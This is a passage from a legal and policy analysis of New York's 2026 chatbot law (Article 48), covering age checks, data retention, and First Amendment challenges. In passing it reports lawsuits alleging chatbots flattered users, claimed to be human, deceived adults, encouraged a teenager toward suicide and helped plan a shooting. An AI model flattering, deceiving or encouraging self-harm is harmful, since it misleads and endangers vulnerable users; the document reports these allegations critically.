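| Fixing a spreadsheet | Almost everything, including memory of how the spreadsheet works | Flattering remarks about the user's skill |
| Planning a holiday over several days | Routes, prices and itineraries | The user's fear of flying, unless they mention it again |
| Getting feedback on a short story | Analysis of the plot, pace and grammar | "I loved the ending" |
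| Practising for a job interview | Likely questions and corrections to the answers | A human interviewer played by the chatbot |
| Writing a romance novel | Plot, dialogue and most scenes | Sexually explicit scenes |
| Talking about a bereavement | Direct replies to what the user says about their grief | Sympathy presented as the chatbot's own feeling, and any reference to the death the next day unless the user mentions it again |

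The table suggests that Harper is partly right about warmth. A chatbot can tell an exhausted new father that his week sounds hard, because that responds directly to what he said. It can't say that it feels for him, because that suggests it has emotions. It is less clear whether small compliments are allowed. Popular AI asks whether "That's a smart question" would count as flattery and finds no direct answer in the text. A cautious operator would remove such phrases, but its chatbot could still be polite and patient.

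Memory is a larger loss for some people. The clause covers health, well-being and "matters personal to the user", so an assistant may remember a spreadsheet's layout but not that the user needs it for a divorce. Many facts are harder to classify. A vegetarian diet, for example, might reflect a cooking preference, a religious commitment or medical advice. Software that sorts personal facts from impersonal ones will make mistakes, and each mistake could bring a penalty. A cautious operator might therefore switch off all memory between sessions for users whose age it hasn't checked, which is more than the statute requires.

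Adults who use an assistant for reference or technical work can thus keep most of its functions without an age check. Those who use it as a coach, a confidant or a diary of a long illness lose much of what they use it for unless they pass one, so Harper's conclusion is close to true for them.

The burden is so broad partly because the law attaches the same condition to all twelve features. An adult needs a check to have a chatbot remember a knee operation, just as for explicit role-play. The legislature could have required a check only for sexual content and other features that more clearly endanger children, and allowed memory and opinions unless the operator knew that the user was a minor. That would have spared many adults the check, but it would also have left memory and opinions available to any teenager who didn't disclose their age.

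### Whether the check means showing a document

Harper's phrase "prove their age" covers both a passport scan and an email check. The difference matters to adults who would accept one but not the other, and which one they face depends on the methods each operator chooses.

From 25 January, the attorney general's social media rules will probably answer most of the objection. According to *紐約與加州的社群平台年齡確認規則與資料保管* (2026), a Chinese-language digest by the anoni.net community, the rules require a platform that accepts government ID to offer an alternative too, with two exceptions. The platform doesn't need an alternative if it offers a zero-knowledge proof, which confirms that the user is an adult without revealing anything else, or if another law already requires it to collect ID.

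The exception for zero-knowledge proofs protects privacy but doesn't necessarily give every adult access to chatbots. If an operator offers a passport upload and a proof based on a digital driving licence, an adult who dislikes handing over documents can use the proof, but an adult with neither a passport nor a licence can't use either method. On social media, that person could appeal without ID, but chatbot users may not have the same right.

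Most older adults can pass a selfie check, so they will rarely need a document. People in their late teens and early twenties are the most likely to need one.

### Where the proof goes

If Harper means that a passport scan or selfie will stay in the user's file, the statute generally forbids that. Section 1804 requires information collected for an age check to be deleted immediately after the attempt, whether or not the user passed. An anonymous method could keep age-check data entirely separate from the user's file, but an operator can offer an ID-free method instead of an anonymous one.

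The operator can probably keep the result of the age check. The deletion duty covers information collected to determine age, and an "adult" label is the outcome of that process. Without some record that an account belongs to an adult, the operator would have to repeat the check in every session.

The duty also exempts information that the operator must keep to comply with state or federal law. This could matter because James's social media rules require platforms to keep a record of each check for five years. The anoni.net digest adds that the record is linked to the user's account and that the rules do not require platforms to keep any other identifying information. If this record-keeping requirement carries over to chatbots, a note that someone passed an email check on 9 March 2027 could be stored with their conversations until 2032.

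Harper would then be right in a limited sense. Such a note reveals much less than a passport and doesn't identify anyone by itself, whereas a subscriber's name and payment card already do. According to the digest, the digital-rights group EFF still considers the five-year records a risk because others could misuse or leak them.

People who chat without an account have more privacy to lose. To remember that such a person is an adult, an operator has to attach the result of the age check to something, such as an account or a file on their device. Someone who has asked about a medical condition without logging in might have to create an account to get the restricted features, and deleting the selfie used for the check would not remove that account.

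The claim about storage applies best when an operator works out a user's age from their conversations. The chat record is then also the proof of age, and the deletion duty probably doesn't cover it.

Companies may also keep data that the law tells them to delete. The digest reports that KrebsOnSecurity, a security news site, found more than twenty identity-verification companies that often kept scans of documents by default and often charged clients extra to stop. A chatbot operator that hires such a company would have to arrange for deletion. James's social media rules bind these outside companies as well as the platforms. Article 48 requires that the information "shall be deleted" but doesn't specify by whom, so an outside company could argue that the duty doesn't apply to it.

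The social media rules let platforms keep using age-check data once they have de-identified it. EFF worries that companies will use this data to train AI models or that someone will later work out whom it describes. Chatbot operators that build their own models have an obvious reason to train on it. Section 1804 doesn't offer de-identification as an alternative to deletion, so as worded it protects adults better than the social media rules do. An operator might still argue that "deleted" has the same meaning in both places.

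### The replies from Hochul and James

Hochul's defence of the law concerns children. At the signing, she said no company should sell them chatbots "pretending to be their friend or more", Stanciuc reports. In July she had defended the social media rules in similar terms, telling reporters they were about "reclaiming childhood", according to Vielkind. These are reasons to restrict what chatbots do with minors, but they don't explain why a 50-year-old should need an age check before an assistant can remember a conversation, except that the operator can't otherwise tell adults from minors.

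James addressed privacy more directly in July, saying that the matter was "not a question of privacy". She was not answering Harper, since she said this when the social media rules were released, three months before Hochul signed the chatbot law. The remark is also hard to accept literally, because her own rules limit what platforms may collect, require them to delete it and make them offer an alternative to government ID in most cases. Those provisions would have little purpose if the checks raised no question of privacy. They are a better reply to Harper than the remark, because they show that the state saw the risk and tried to reduce it.

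The social media rules are a weaker answer for chatbots, because conversations often reveal more than a list of the accounts someone follows. A user who follows several cancer charities on social media may tell a chatbot their diagnosis, what the doctor said and what they haven't yet told their family. The same age check is therefore more sensitive when the company running it also holds that kind of record.

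New York could also argue that adults benefit from the default. In October 2026, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults, as Marc Levy of the Associated Press reported. Adults who have never passed an age check get a chatbot that doesn't flatter them or pretend to love them, and some may be better off. But Article 48 describes its restrictions as protection for minors, and any adult can remove them with a selfie. Protecting adults is therefore at most a side effect, and many adults would decline the protection.

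### EPIC's proposal to switch the features off by default

Some privacy advocates accept age checks under certain conditions. EPIC filed two court briefs defending California's law on addictive social media feeds, SB 976, including its age-check requirement. EPIC would address the burden on adults by reducing the number of people who need a check.

EPIC (2024) first suggested this approach to James's office before she had drafted the social media rules. A platform would switch off personalised feeds and night notifications for everyone, and check the ages only of users who asked to turn them on and had no parent's consent. It could also avoid age checks by ordering posts in a way the law permits and sending no notifications at night.

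In its 2025 comments, EPIC added a fallback for platforms that ask for everyone's age at the start. Those platforms would have to let users skip the check, and would treat anyone who did as a minor until that person asked for a restricted feature and passed the check. EPIC also wanted James to guarantee an ordinary feed to people who didn't want a check, and to stop platforms from charging minors or their parents more because of the restrictions.

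EPIC argued that this would reduce the data that platforms collect and keep the rest of the platform open to everyone, "deflating the constitutional arguments against the law". New York's social media law gives users much of what EPIC wanted. People who don't confirm their age can still use a platform and see posts from accounts they follow, according to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026), the English edition of the anoni.net digest.

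EPIC made its proposal for social media, and only part of it transfers easily to chatbots. Memory can be a setting that requires an age check. If a woman asked an assistant to keep track of her recovery from knee surgery, it could tell her about the requirement, and she could take the check or keep her own notes and paste them in each time. Explicit role-play could work the same way. Flattery and personal opinions are harder to switch off because they can appear in any sentence the model writes.

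Checking only people who ask for restricted features also gives them less privacy, because the record of a check shows that they asked for one. If the operator checked every user, the record would show only that someone uses the service. New York's broad list of restricted features protects people somewhat, since a person who wanted memory would have the same record as a person who wanted explicit role-play, provided the operator doesn't note which feature prompted the check.

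Article 48 permits EPIC's arrangement but does not require it. James could encourage it through rules under section 1803, for example by giving operators a grace period to fix occasional slips in a limited version. It is less clear that she could force operators to serve people who decline the check. She can only carry out and enforce the article, which restricts what operators may provide and gives nobody a right to a chatbot. The legislature could add such a right, which would answer Harper's "must" more directly than any improvement in the accuracy of age checks.

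### Adults who give up

Error rates alone don't show how many adults will go without the restricted features, because some people abandon a check they could have passed. The best available figure is a state estimate, cited in NetChoice's complaint against the social media rules, that 25% of users who reach an appeal may be deterred from completing it.

The one-quarter dropout figure applies only to adults who reach the appeal stage, and most adults should never need an appeal. Suppose 100,000 adults ask for a restricted feature and 5% fail every method on offer. If all 5,000 went on to the appeal stage and a quarter dropped out, 1,250 adults, or 1.25% of the original group, would lose the feature. If 20% failed every method, 5,000 adults, or 5%, would lose it. Both failure rates are assumptions for illustration.

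Many of the people who drop out would probably be younger adults. In the rough calculation from test results, about 8% of 18-year-olds would fail both a selfie check and an email check. If 25% of them dropped out, that would exclude 2% of all 18-year-olds, and more if people who fail one check are more likely to fail the other.

NetChoice has an interest in making the burden look large, but the estimate is the state's own, so it is harder for New York to dismiss. It is still a forecast, and it concerns social media, where a platform has ten working days to answer an appeal or ask for more evidence, according to the anoni.net digest. Someone who wants help preparing for a hospital appointment on Friday may not think an appeal is worth starting.

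The estimate also leaves out everyone who gives up before an appeal. An adult who sees a request for a selfie and closes the window has not failed a check, so that person is counted in neither the error rates nor the 25%. Harper's argument applies most directly to these adults, and better software wouldn't help them, because they object to the request itself. The adults TechRadar described as stuck in ChatGPT's teen mode had a similar objection. Their complaints show that some adults are reluctant to prove their age, but there is no good figure for how common this is among chatbot users.

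The social media rules will produce better evidence about wrongful rejections than about people who give up. According to the digest, each annual certification must list how often a method misclassifies people aged 18 to 30. These are the adults most at risk of a wrong result. To learn how many people give up, James would need to know how many see a request for a check, how many start one and how many finish. She could ask chatbot operators for these totals without collecting names.

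Adults who don't complete the age check can still get help with things such as a pancake recipe if the operator offers a limited version, but they lose the whole service if the operator checks everyone at sign-up. Some could run a model on their own computer instead, but this takes technical skill and suitable hardware.

### California's age signal from the device

California's AB 1043 requires much less of adults. It makes companies such as Apple and Google, whose operating systems run most phones, pass an age signal to apps that request one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October 2025 with the support of large technology companies, according to a law firm's guide, *FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act California Youth Safety on the Internet* (2025). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as Article 48. *New York and California Age Gating Rules Go Into Effect* (Alajaji, 2026)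 still gave that date in late November.

The user enters a birth date or an age on the device, and the operating system places them in an age bracket. When they open an app, its developer receives the bracket. An adult could therefore enter a birth date once and use several chatbots without giving any of them a selfie, an email history or a passport. The guide contrasts this with separate checks by individual sites, each of which creates another store of data that could leak.

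The signal's weakness is that it depends on what somebody typed. It may be more reliable than a selfie check when a mother sets up her nine-year-old's phone and enters the right date, but a 16-year-old setting up his own phone can add two years to his age. New York's interim standard rules out self-declared adulthood, so such a signal would not count as evidence that a user is an adult. EPIC also wanted James to exclude self-declaration from her social media rules because so many minors would pass. A signal that a user is a minor would be more useful in New York.

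EFF also opposes the California approach. Its *A.B. 1043's Internet Age Gates Hurt Everyone* (2026) argues that the law can lead to censorship even without requiring anyone to verify an age. The law treats the age signal as giving a developer actual knowledge of the user's age, which could make the developer liable under other laws. Developers may respond by shutting out minors, who have a First Amendment right to use most apps. EFF also points out that many families, especially low-income ones, share devices, so the signal may describe the wrong person. Small and open-source developers would have to build systems to handle the signal, which could strengthen the companies that already dominate operating systems.

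EFF's objection about data matters more to Harper's argument than the risk of wrongly excluding minors. EFF warns that people may have to give age information to more companies than ever, because California's law covers computers and mobile devices broadly and might extend to products such as smart watches. Even a calculator app with no features unsuitable for children could receive a user's age bracket. New York asks for more revealing information, but only from people who use certain features of certain chatbots. An adult who uses one chatbot and 80 other apps might reasonably prefer either system. But an age bracket is far less useful to a thief than a passport scan, so the California signal is less risky for most adults.

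EFF prefers a strong privacy law for people of all ages to either kind of age gate. Such a law could limit how a chatbot operator uses what adults tell it about their health worries, without requiring an age check. It would do less about the conduct that led to Article 48, since a chatbot can encourage a teenager to keep secrets from his parents without misusing any data.

California has not settled on the device signal as its only method. *California Steps Back From Dangerous Expansion of its Age-Gating Law* (Alajaji, 2026) reported that the legislature dropped plans in July 2026 to expand the state's age-gating law through another bill, A.B. 1856. But the state's separate social media laws will still require platforms to confirm that users are adults before showing them personalised feeds. California seems to accept a self-declared age for apps in general but not for features it considers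 addictive.

A device could also use a zero-knowledge proof to send a signal based on an official record. Google released publicly available software for such proofs in July 2025, and the European Union's age-verification system takes a similar approach, according to the anoni.net digest. A chatbot operator would then have no document to store with the chats. New York's rules allow this method but do not require it.

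## November 2026: the objection that the law is a speech code for software

Harper's other objection is that Article 48 lists things a chatbot may not say, so New York is regulating speech, not product safety. This objection would remain even if every adult could pass an age check instantly. States can set product safety standards fairly freely, but courts usually apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content.

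The law's wording gives this objection initial support. Nine of the twelve restricted features consist of generating some kind of output. A tenth, deceiving minors about what the chatbot is, also largely concerns output, because the New York State Senate's text defines "deceptive as to minors" in terms of outputs.

FIRE, a free-speech group, made a similar complaint about the companion safeguards law and about S 5668, which would also shut down some companion chatbots for 24 hours after a user expressed thoughts of self-harm. It compared them with efforts to regulate social media in five other states, which had led to injunctions, repeals and vetoes. Article 48 has no shutdown rule, but it controls how a chatbot phrases its replies much more than the 2025 law does.

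### Which restrictions limit speech

The objection fits some of the restricted features better than others. Some involve serious harm, such as encouraging suicide or drug abuse, urging a user to keep secrets, and producing sexually explicit material. Nobody has a right to produce child sexual abuse material, which is already illegal, and few people would defend a chatbot that coaches a 14-year-old in self-harm.

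Even so, the clause on self-harm could restrict argument as well as encouragement. Suppose a philosophy student asks a chatbot for the best case that a terminally ill person may rationally choose to die. The chatbot could safely write the case against, but the case in favour might count as an "endorsement" of suicide. Courts are especially suspicious of laws that allow one side of an argument and forbid the other, so the clause could be open to challenge in unusual cases despite its wide public support.

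Restrictions on claiming to be human are closer to ordinary consumer protection, because governments have long punished fraud. But fraud generally requires a false statement that someone relies on and is harmed by. New York's standard for deceiving minors is looser, because an output only needs the "capacity or tendency" to deceive them, including "credulous and unthinking" ones. A separate clause covers chatbots that play openly fictional humans. A teenager who asks an app to play a suspect in a murder mystery knows that the suspect isn't real, so preventing deception is a poor reason to restrict that game.

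The phrase "speech code" best fits the clauses that restrict a manner of speaking, which cover personal opinions, flattery and unprompted remarks about the user's feelings. These clauses apply to any subject, and most of what they cover would be ordinary coming from a teacher or a hairdresser. They still depend on content, because nobody can tell whether a reply is flattering without reading it. The flattery clause also treats praise and criticism differently, since a chatbot may tell a 16-year-old that her song is dreadful but may not call a mediocre song a masterpiece.

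The phrase "speech code" fits the memory clause worst. A chatbot can tell a user that headaches can come from poor sleep if he mentions his headaches today, but the same sentence might be unlawful if he last mentioned them a week ago. The clause therefore restricts the use of stored information rather than a kind of output. An opponent could answer that a chatbot can only use the information by saying something, but privacy laws often limit what companies do with personal data without dictating what they say.

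### Whose speech a chatbot's output might be

The First Amendment protects people and organisations, so a chatbot has no speech rights of its own. Anyone who asks a court to protect a chatbot's output has to show whose rights a restriction would affect.

The free-speech right at issue most naturally belongs to the user. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* that the right to receive information lets Americans encounter ideas regardless of their source. On this view, a woman who asks a chatbot to criticise her business plan has an interest in hearing the criticism even though no human wrote it.

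Barthold also claims protection for AI companies because they make expressive choices when they select training data, decide how a model should behave and set its guardrails. This argument is stronger for some companies than for others. A company that trains its model to be warm and encouraging has chosen a tone, somewhat as a magazine does, while a clothing brand that licenses an AI model for its chat window has chosen much less. If a model learned to flatter only because users rated flattering replies highly, the company may have to argue that it chose a behavior it never intended.

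EFF adds that output can reflect the expressive choices of users as well as developers. For example, when a novelist directs a chatbot in writing a villain's love letter, the letter is partly the novelist's work.

Others think the output isn't speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida lawsuit over a teenager's death, TLPC, a law clinic at the University of Colorado, filed a brief arguing this on the grounds that language models generate text by applying statistical methods to training data, without human intent or expressive purpose. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* draws on a 2021 article by Emily Bender and others, which described language models as combining words by probability "without any reference to meaning".

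The argument from intent is stronger against the idea that a chatbot speaks than against the user's right to listen, because a reader can learn from a text no matter what produced it. The argument also fits a raw language model better than a commercial chatbot, since the company has usually shaped the chatbot's tone and decided what it should refuse.

Free-speech groups warn against leaving chatbot output unprotected. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), also filed in *Garcia*, says the government would then have "almost limitless power" over what information AI systems may provide. EFF gives the example of a government banning chatbots that criticise it. These are good reasons to give output some protection, but they don't show that a rule against telling children "I love you" should face the same test as a ban on political criticism.

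### What the judge decided in *Garcia*

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion app Character.AI, and Google in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment gave users a right to receive the chatbot's output.

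In May 2025, Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had once let a beer seller challenge a law on behalf of young men who wanted to buy beer. But those rights mattered only if the chatbot's output was speech, and at that stage of the case she was "not prepared to hold" that it was. *The Listener's First Amendment* points out the tension in letting the company assert its users' right to receive speech without yet holding that the output was speech.

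The companies had compared their chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media, but Conway thought they hadn't explained how chatbot output was similar. She also relied on a separate opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had wondered whether a human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a decision to an AI tool. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that situation. She did not rule that chatbot output lacks protection, and the companies could have raised the argument again later with more evidence.

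Many free-speech advocates disliked the ruling. *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025), from the conservative think tank AEI, called it surprising and unfortunate that chatbot output might not be speech. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argued that stringing words together is the definition of speech, and that the judge should have asked who was speaking. He also criticised the companies' apparent strategy of emphasising what users had a right to hear and avoiding the claim that they were the publishers. That claim could have hurt them in a defamation case, but by avoiding it they gave up some of their best arguments.

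The case ended before Conway could return to the question. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the suit, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Fortune (2026) reported that the court filings contained no admission of liability. Even without a settlement, a preliminary order from a trial judge in Florida would not bind a court in New York.

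### Rulings and pending cases in 2026

*Garcia* was one of six lawsuits that teenagers' families had filed by October 2025 over chatbots made by Character.AI or OpenAI, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). But Columbia Journalism Review reported on 2 July 2026 that courts had still given no definitive guidance on whether chatbot output is speech.

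In a pending federal case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the mass shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband, and she argues that the First Amendment doesn't shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. A ruling for her might be of limited help to New York, because a court could hold that nobody has a right to help plan a murder without deciding anything about flattery or opinions.

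The Supreme Court's March 2026 ruling on human therapists, *Chiles v. Salazar*, may matter more. It concerned a Colorado law that barred licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, argued that the law restricted her speech. Colorado replied that it was regulating professional conduct. Eight of the nine justices sided with Chiles, holding that her speech did not become conduct merely because the state called it that or because someone could describe it as a treatment.

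New York's law is open to a similar criticism because it calls its restrictions "design features" but defines most of them by what the chatbot outputs. The Court also contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, which require proof that a breach of duty caused an injury. Article 48 allows penalties even if nobody was harmed.

Still, the comparison is limited because Chiles is a person expressing her own views, so the Court didn't have to ask whose speech was at stake. Colorado's law also took sides, since it allowed counsellors to support a client's gender transition but not to discourage it. New York's clause on opinions does not take sides in that way. A chatbot may not tell a minor that it personally thinks taxes are too high or too low.

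### Minors' right to receive speech

The First Amendment applies to Article 48 even though the law aims to protect children. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that states have no "free-floating power to restrict the ideas to which children may be exposed", as MediaPost's *Mississippi Can't Enforce Social Media Law Against Meta, YouTube And Others* recounts.

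*Brown* helps critics of New York's law because the Court explained why video games count as speech. Games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot, as books and films do, and also through the player's interaction with a virtual world. Some chatbots do the same. *Brown* clearly protects a detective game with scripted suspects, and it would be odd for the game to lose all of that protection if the studio replaced the script with a model that improvises the suspects' lines. Yet Article 48 would bar the studio from giving a known minor a suspect who seems human.

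New York's law is also stricter than California's in that it gives parents no way to unlock a restricted feature, whereas California let parents buy the games for their children. A father who thinks the detective game is harmless can't approve it for his 17-year-old son.

*Brown* fits the rest of Article 48 less well, because California restricted games for depicting a particular subject, violence. A minor in New York can still ask a chatbot about war, religion or abortion and get a full answer, as long as the chatbot doesn't present the answer as its own opinion or pretend to care about the user. New York can argue that this leaves nearly all ideas available to children. A critic would answer that the manner of expression is part of speech, and that telling a story without human characters changes the story.

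Evidence could also be a problem for the state. In *Brown*, the Court rejected California's research because it showed only a correlation between violent games and aggression, not causation. Supporters of New York's law rely partly on a survey of how many teenagers use AI companions, which is weaker evidence of harm than a correlation. They can also point to individual deaths, including Adam Raine's, but those cases support the restriction on encouraging suicide better than the one on praising an essay.

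In February 2026 a federal court in Virginia blocked a state law that would have limited minors' daily time on social media. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) took the ruling to mean that states have a legitimate interest in protecting children online but must pursue it within the First Amendment's limits.

### The state's reply about design and deception

New York can reply that it is regulating how companies build a product children use, and acting against deception. It can add that adults lose nothing permanently, because anyone who passes an age check may receive every restricted feature the operator offers and other laws allow.

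*Garcia* supports the part about design. Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from the ideas in it. Her examples of design choices included failing to confirm users' ages and programming the characters to use human mannerisms, both of which Article 48 addresses.

She also let a deceptive-practices claim go ahead. Garcia alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and some carried labels such as "Psychologist" or "Therapist". Goldman objected that this was part of the app's content, closer to gameplay than to advertising. His objection is persuasive for a character everyone recognises from a television series, but much less so for a chatbot labelled "Therapist" that a distressed 14-year-old consults about his mental health.

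A California ruling from August 2026 offers further support. In *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, Judge Edward Davila (2026) refused to block the state's limits on personalised feeds for minors, which TikTok, Meta and YouTube had challenged on free-speech grounds. According to EPIC, the judge distinguished curating a feed to express something, such as by removing hate speech, from using features that maximise engagement whatever the content. EPIC filed a brief supporting the state, so its account may favour a broad reading of the ruling.

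If other courts accept that distinction, it would help New York defend some restrictions more than others. A memory system can bring up personal details to keep users coming back, regardless of their content, so it resembles a feed that promotes whatever people watch longest. The distinction would help less with restrictions on flattery, which exists only in what the chatbot says.

A court can block a law on free speech grounds even if the law describes what it regulates as a feature. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked an Arkansas statute that barred social media platforms from using designs, algorithms or features that they know can cause harm. The judge found that the statute probably prohibited too much protected speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Arkansas Social Media Safety Law Blocked in Another Win for Tech* (2025).

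Goldman goes further and calls the distinction between an app's defects and its expression illusory, because nobody can discuss the defects without discussing what the app does. He cites an Illinois ruling on the game platform Roblox, in which the court thought that calling the platform addictive was another way of saying its interactive features were engaging.

Goldman overstates the point. A court can tell the difference between a missing button for reporting abuse and a line of dialogue. But New York's law mostly concerns dialogue. The state could have regulated how operators build chatbots, for instance by requiring them to test for flattery before release and fix what they find. California did something similar in September 2026, when it required chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove those risks and submit to an independent audit, ABC News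 reports. Such duties can still affect what a chatbot says, but they don't penalize each sentence.

The state's point about adults depends on the age check. An adult who passes may hear anything the operator offers, but one who declines, or who fails by mistake, gets replies in the style that New York considers suitable for a child. The law limits speech for that person, even though its purpose is to protect children. Under the law in *Brown*, an adult could buy a violent game as easily as before, and if a shop asked for proof of age, it did so once, at the till. New York's best response is that providing a selfie or an email address is a small burden. Whether the Constitution allows a state to impose that burden on ordinary conversation depends partly on how far courts extend the 2025 ruling on pornography sites.

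New York may also have to explain why a milder rule wouldn't be enough. The companion safeguards law already makes companion chatbots remind users that they aren't talking to a human. If a court applied strict scrutiny, an opponent could argue that extending those reminders to general assistants would prevent deception while leaving everyone free to enjoy a fictional character. The state could answer that a teenager may know a chatbot is a machine and still become attached to it. That answer is plausible, but it defends the law as a protection against dependence, not deception.

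### Praise for homework and "What do you think?"

Courts can also strike down a law because people can't tell what it forbids. They ask whether the law gives fair notice and whether officials could enforce it arbitrarily, and they are stricter when it affects speech. In this law, the problem is easiest to see in a chatbot's everyday replies.

Suppose a 15-year-old asks a general assistant for feedback on a history essay. She then says she can't decide between chemistry and geography next year, and asks, "What do you think?" The table lists some possible answers and how Article 48 might apply to each. These readings are plausible, but no court has confirmed them.

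| Reply | Does a restriction apply? |
|---|---|
| "You explain the alliances clearly" | Probably not, if the essay does explain them clearly |
| "Great work!" | Unclear, especially if the essay is average |
| "You're the most gifted student I've ever taught" | Almost certainly, as flattery and as a claim to be her teacher |
| "You need chemistry for most medical degrees" | Probably not, because it gives a fact |
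| "Chemistry is the better choice" | Unclear, because it gives a judgement without saying whose |
| "I'd go for chemistry" | Probably, as a personal opinion |

Flattery ordinarily means excessive or insincere praise. Sincerity is not a useful test for a machine, so a regulator would have to decide whether the praise was excessive, which depends on how good the essay is. The attorney general's lawyers might therefore have to judge the quality of homework. The original bill largely avoided this problem by tying flattery to the user's safety.

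The clause on opinions is somewhat clearer. It covers outputs "framed as" the chatbot's own opinions, which suggests that wording matters more than substance. Popular AI asks whether a chatbot answering "What do you think?" must avoid ordinary opinion-like phrasing, and on this reading it must. An operator could comply by training its model not to say "I think" or "I'd". But the student would get the same advice, and "Chemistry is the better choice" may sound more authoritative than "I'd go for chemistry". This reading gives operators the clearest rule but does little to protect children.

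Justine Gluck, the policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum who called several categories broadly worded or undefined, told the Associated Press that this raises questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" and could complicate enforcement. In the same report, on ABC News, she described a shift from basic disclosures and crisis protocols to rules on the underlying design and operation of chatbots. That is closer to how New York would describe the law than to an attack on it as a speech code. She also said other states could adopt New York's or California's approach next year, so any unclear wording could spread.

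Her criticism applies to some clauses much more than others. The law takes its definition of sexually explicit conduct from a federal criminal statute, so operators can look up what it means. Article 48 doesn't define "flattery", "sycophancy" or "emotional appeals". Courts don't strike down a new law just because they can imagine a hard case, but uncertain cases are common here because almost every conversation with a tutor involves praise or advice.

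Operators will probably respond to this doubt by being cautious. With penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, a tutoring company has little reason to test in court whether "Great work!" is lawful. It could remove most praise for students and for adults who haven't passed a check, including accurate praise that the law may well allow. A child who struggles with reading would then be corrected with little encouragement for progress.

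### Features that the attorney general can add

One of the twelve clauses lets the attorney general add to the list, by regulation, any other design feature that simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or that is "deceptive as to minors". For example, she might add messages in which a chatbot tells a child it has missed them. This power is useful because companies can change their products faster than the legislature can amend a law.

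It also means the official who enforces the list can extend it. The part about companionship has a fairly clear limit, but the part about deception doesn't. Elsewhere, the statute restricts deception about the chatbot's mechanical and non-sentient nature, but the clause on added features doesn't repeat those words. Read literally, that clause could let an attorney general restrict outputs she considers misleading to children on any subject, such as vaccines or elections.

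A court would probably reject such a broad reading, since the law as a whole concerns companion features and the clause requires a "design feature". A future attorney general with a political reason to use the power poses more risk than James, who has written no rules for chatbots. FIRE's warning about limitless power applies best to this part of Article 48. The legislature could remove most of the risk by adding that the deception must concern the chatbot's nature or its relationship with the user.

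The attorney general could also clarify the law in her rules. She could state that accurate praise for schoolwork isn't flattery, or publish examples of acceptable answers to a request for advice. Such rules would answer much of the vagueness objection, though she can't repeal a clause the legislature wrote.

If James leaves the clauses as they are, a court could strike down some and keep the rest, because under the act a ruling against one part doesn't affect the others. The clauses on opinions, flattery and fictional characters are the most vulnerable to the speech-code argument, and those on memory and sexual abuse material are the least. After such a ruling, fewer adults would have to prove their age, because an operator could offer a friendly assistant with opinions to everyone in New York and check the ages only of people who wanted it to remember personal matters or take part in explicit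 role-play.

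## November and December 2026: lawsuits and federal action that could change the age check

NetChoice, the technology trade group, sued New York twice in November 2026 over laws other than Article 48. The first suit, filed on 13 November, challenges a law that will make websites display warnings written by the state, according to *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026). The second, *NetChoice v. James*, filed on 23 November, challenges the SAFE for Kids Act.

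Someone else may have sued over the chatbot law separately, or may still sue. Either way, *NetChoice v. James* could affect chatbots, because Article 48 takes its age-check methods from the Act that NetChoice wants a judge to block. In early December, Article 48 was still due to take effect on 1 January.

### What NetChoice wants in *NetChoice v. James*

NetChoice filed the case in the federal court for the Southern District of New York, seeking an order to stop Attorney General James from enforcing the Act. *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules before January* (2026) reports that NetChoice argues the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech and burdening the privacy of adults who want to keep their personalised feeds.

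The suit relies on the First Amendment, which binds the states through the Fourteenth, and on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. Section 230 could matter because a feed is mostly users' posts, so a penalty for showing the feed to a teenager may look like a penalty for publishing those posts.

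The argument about adults' anonymity is the closest to the chatbot dispute. NetChoice has built its cases on the claim that age checks place an identity-based burden on access to lawful speech, according to Biometric Update's *Court signals NetChoice faces tougher road on age check laws*. In July, NetChoice warned that New York's rules would create "a new tool for tracking people's online activity".

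Suppose a woman uses an account under a false name to read about a rare illness. If the platform asks for an email address to check her age, and she also uses that address with her bank, someone could connect the account to her. New York's best answer is that she can refuse the check and lose only the recommendations. A chatbot user has that option only if the operator offers a limited version.

The state has responded publicly that the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms, and that parents can allow those features. This doesn't answer the objection about adults' anonymity.

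The judge has 63 days between the filing and 25 January to decide whether to block the Act before it takes effect. To get an early order, NetChoice must show that the balance of harms favours it, as well as make a good constitutional argument. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce its social media age checks while a NetChoice lawsuit continued. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed, although he thought the law was probably unconstitutional, according to Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court Allows Social Media Age Check Law for Now* (2025). In his view, NetChoice had not shown that the balance of harms favoured it at that stage. A company may therefore have to run age checks for years under a law that a court eventually strikes down.

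### How far *Paxton* supports age checks for adults

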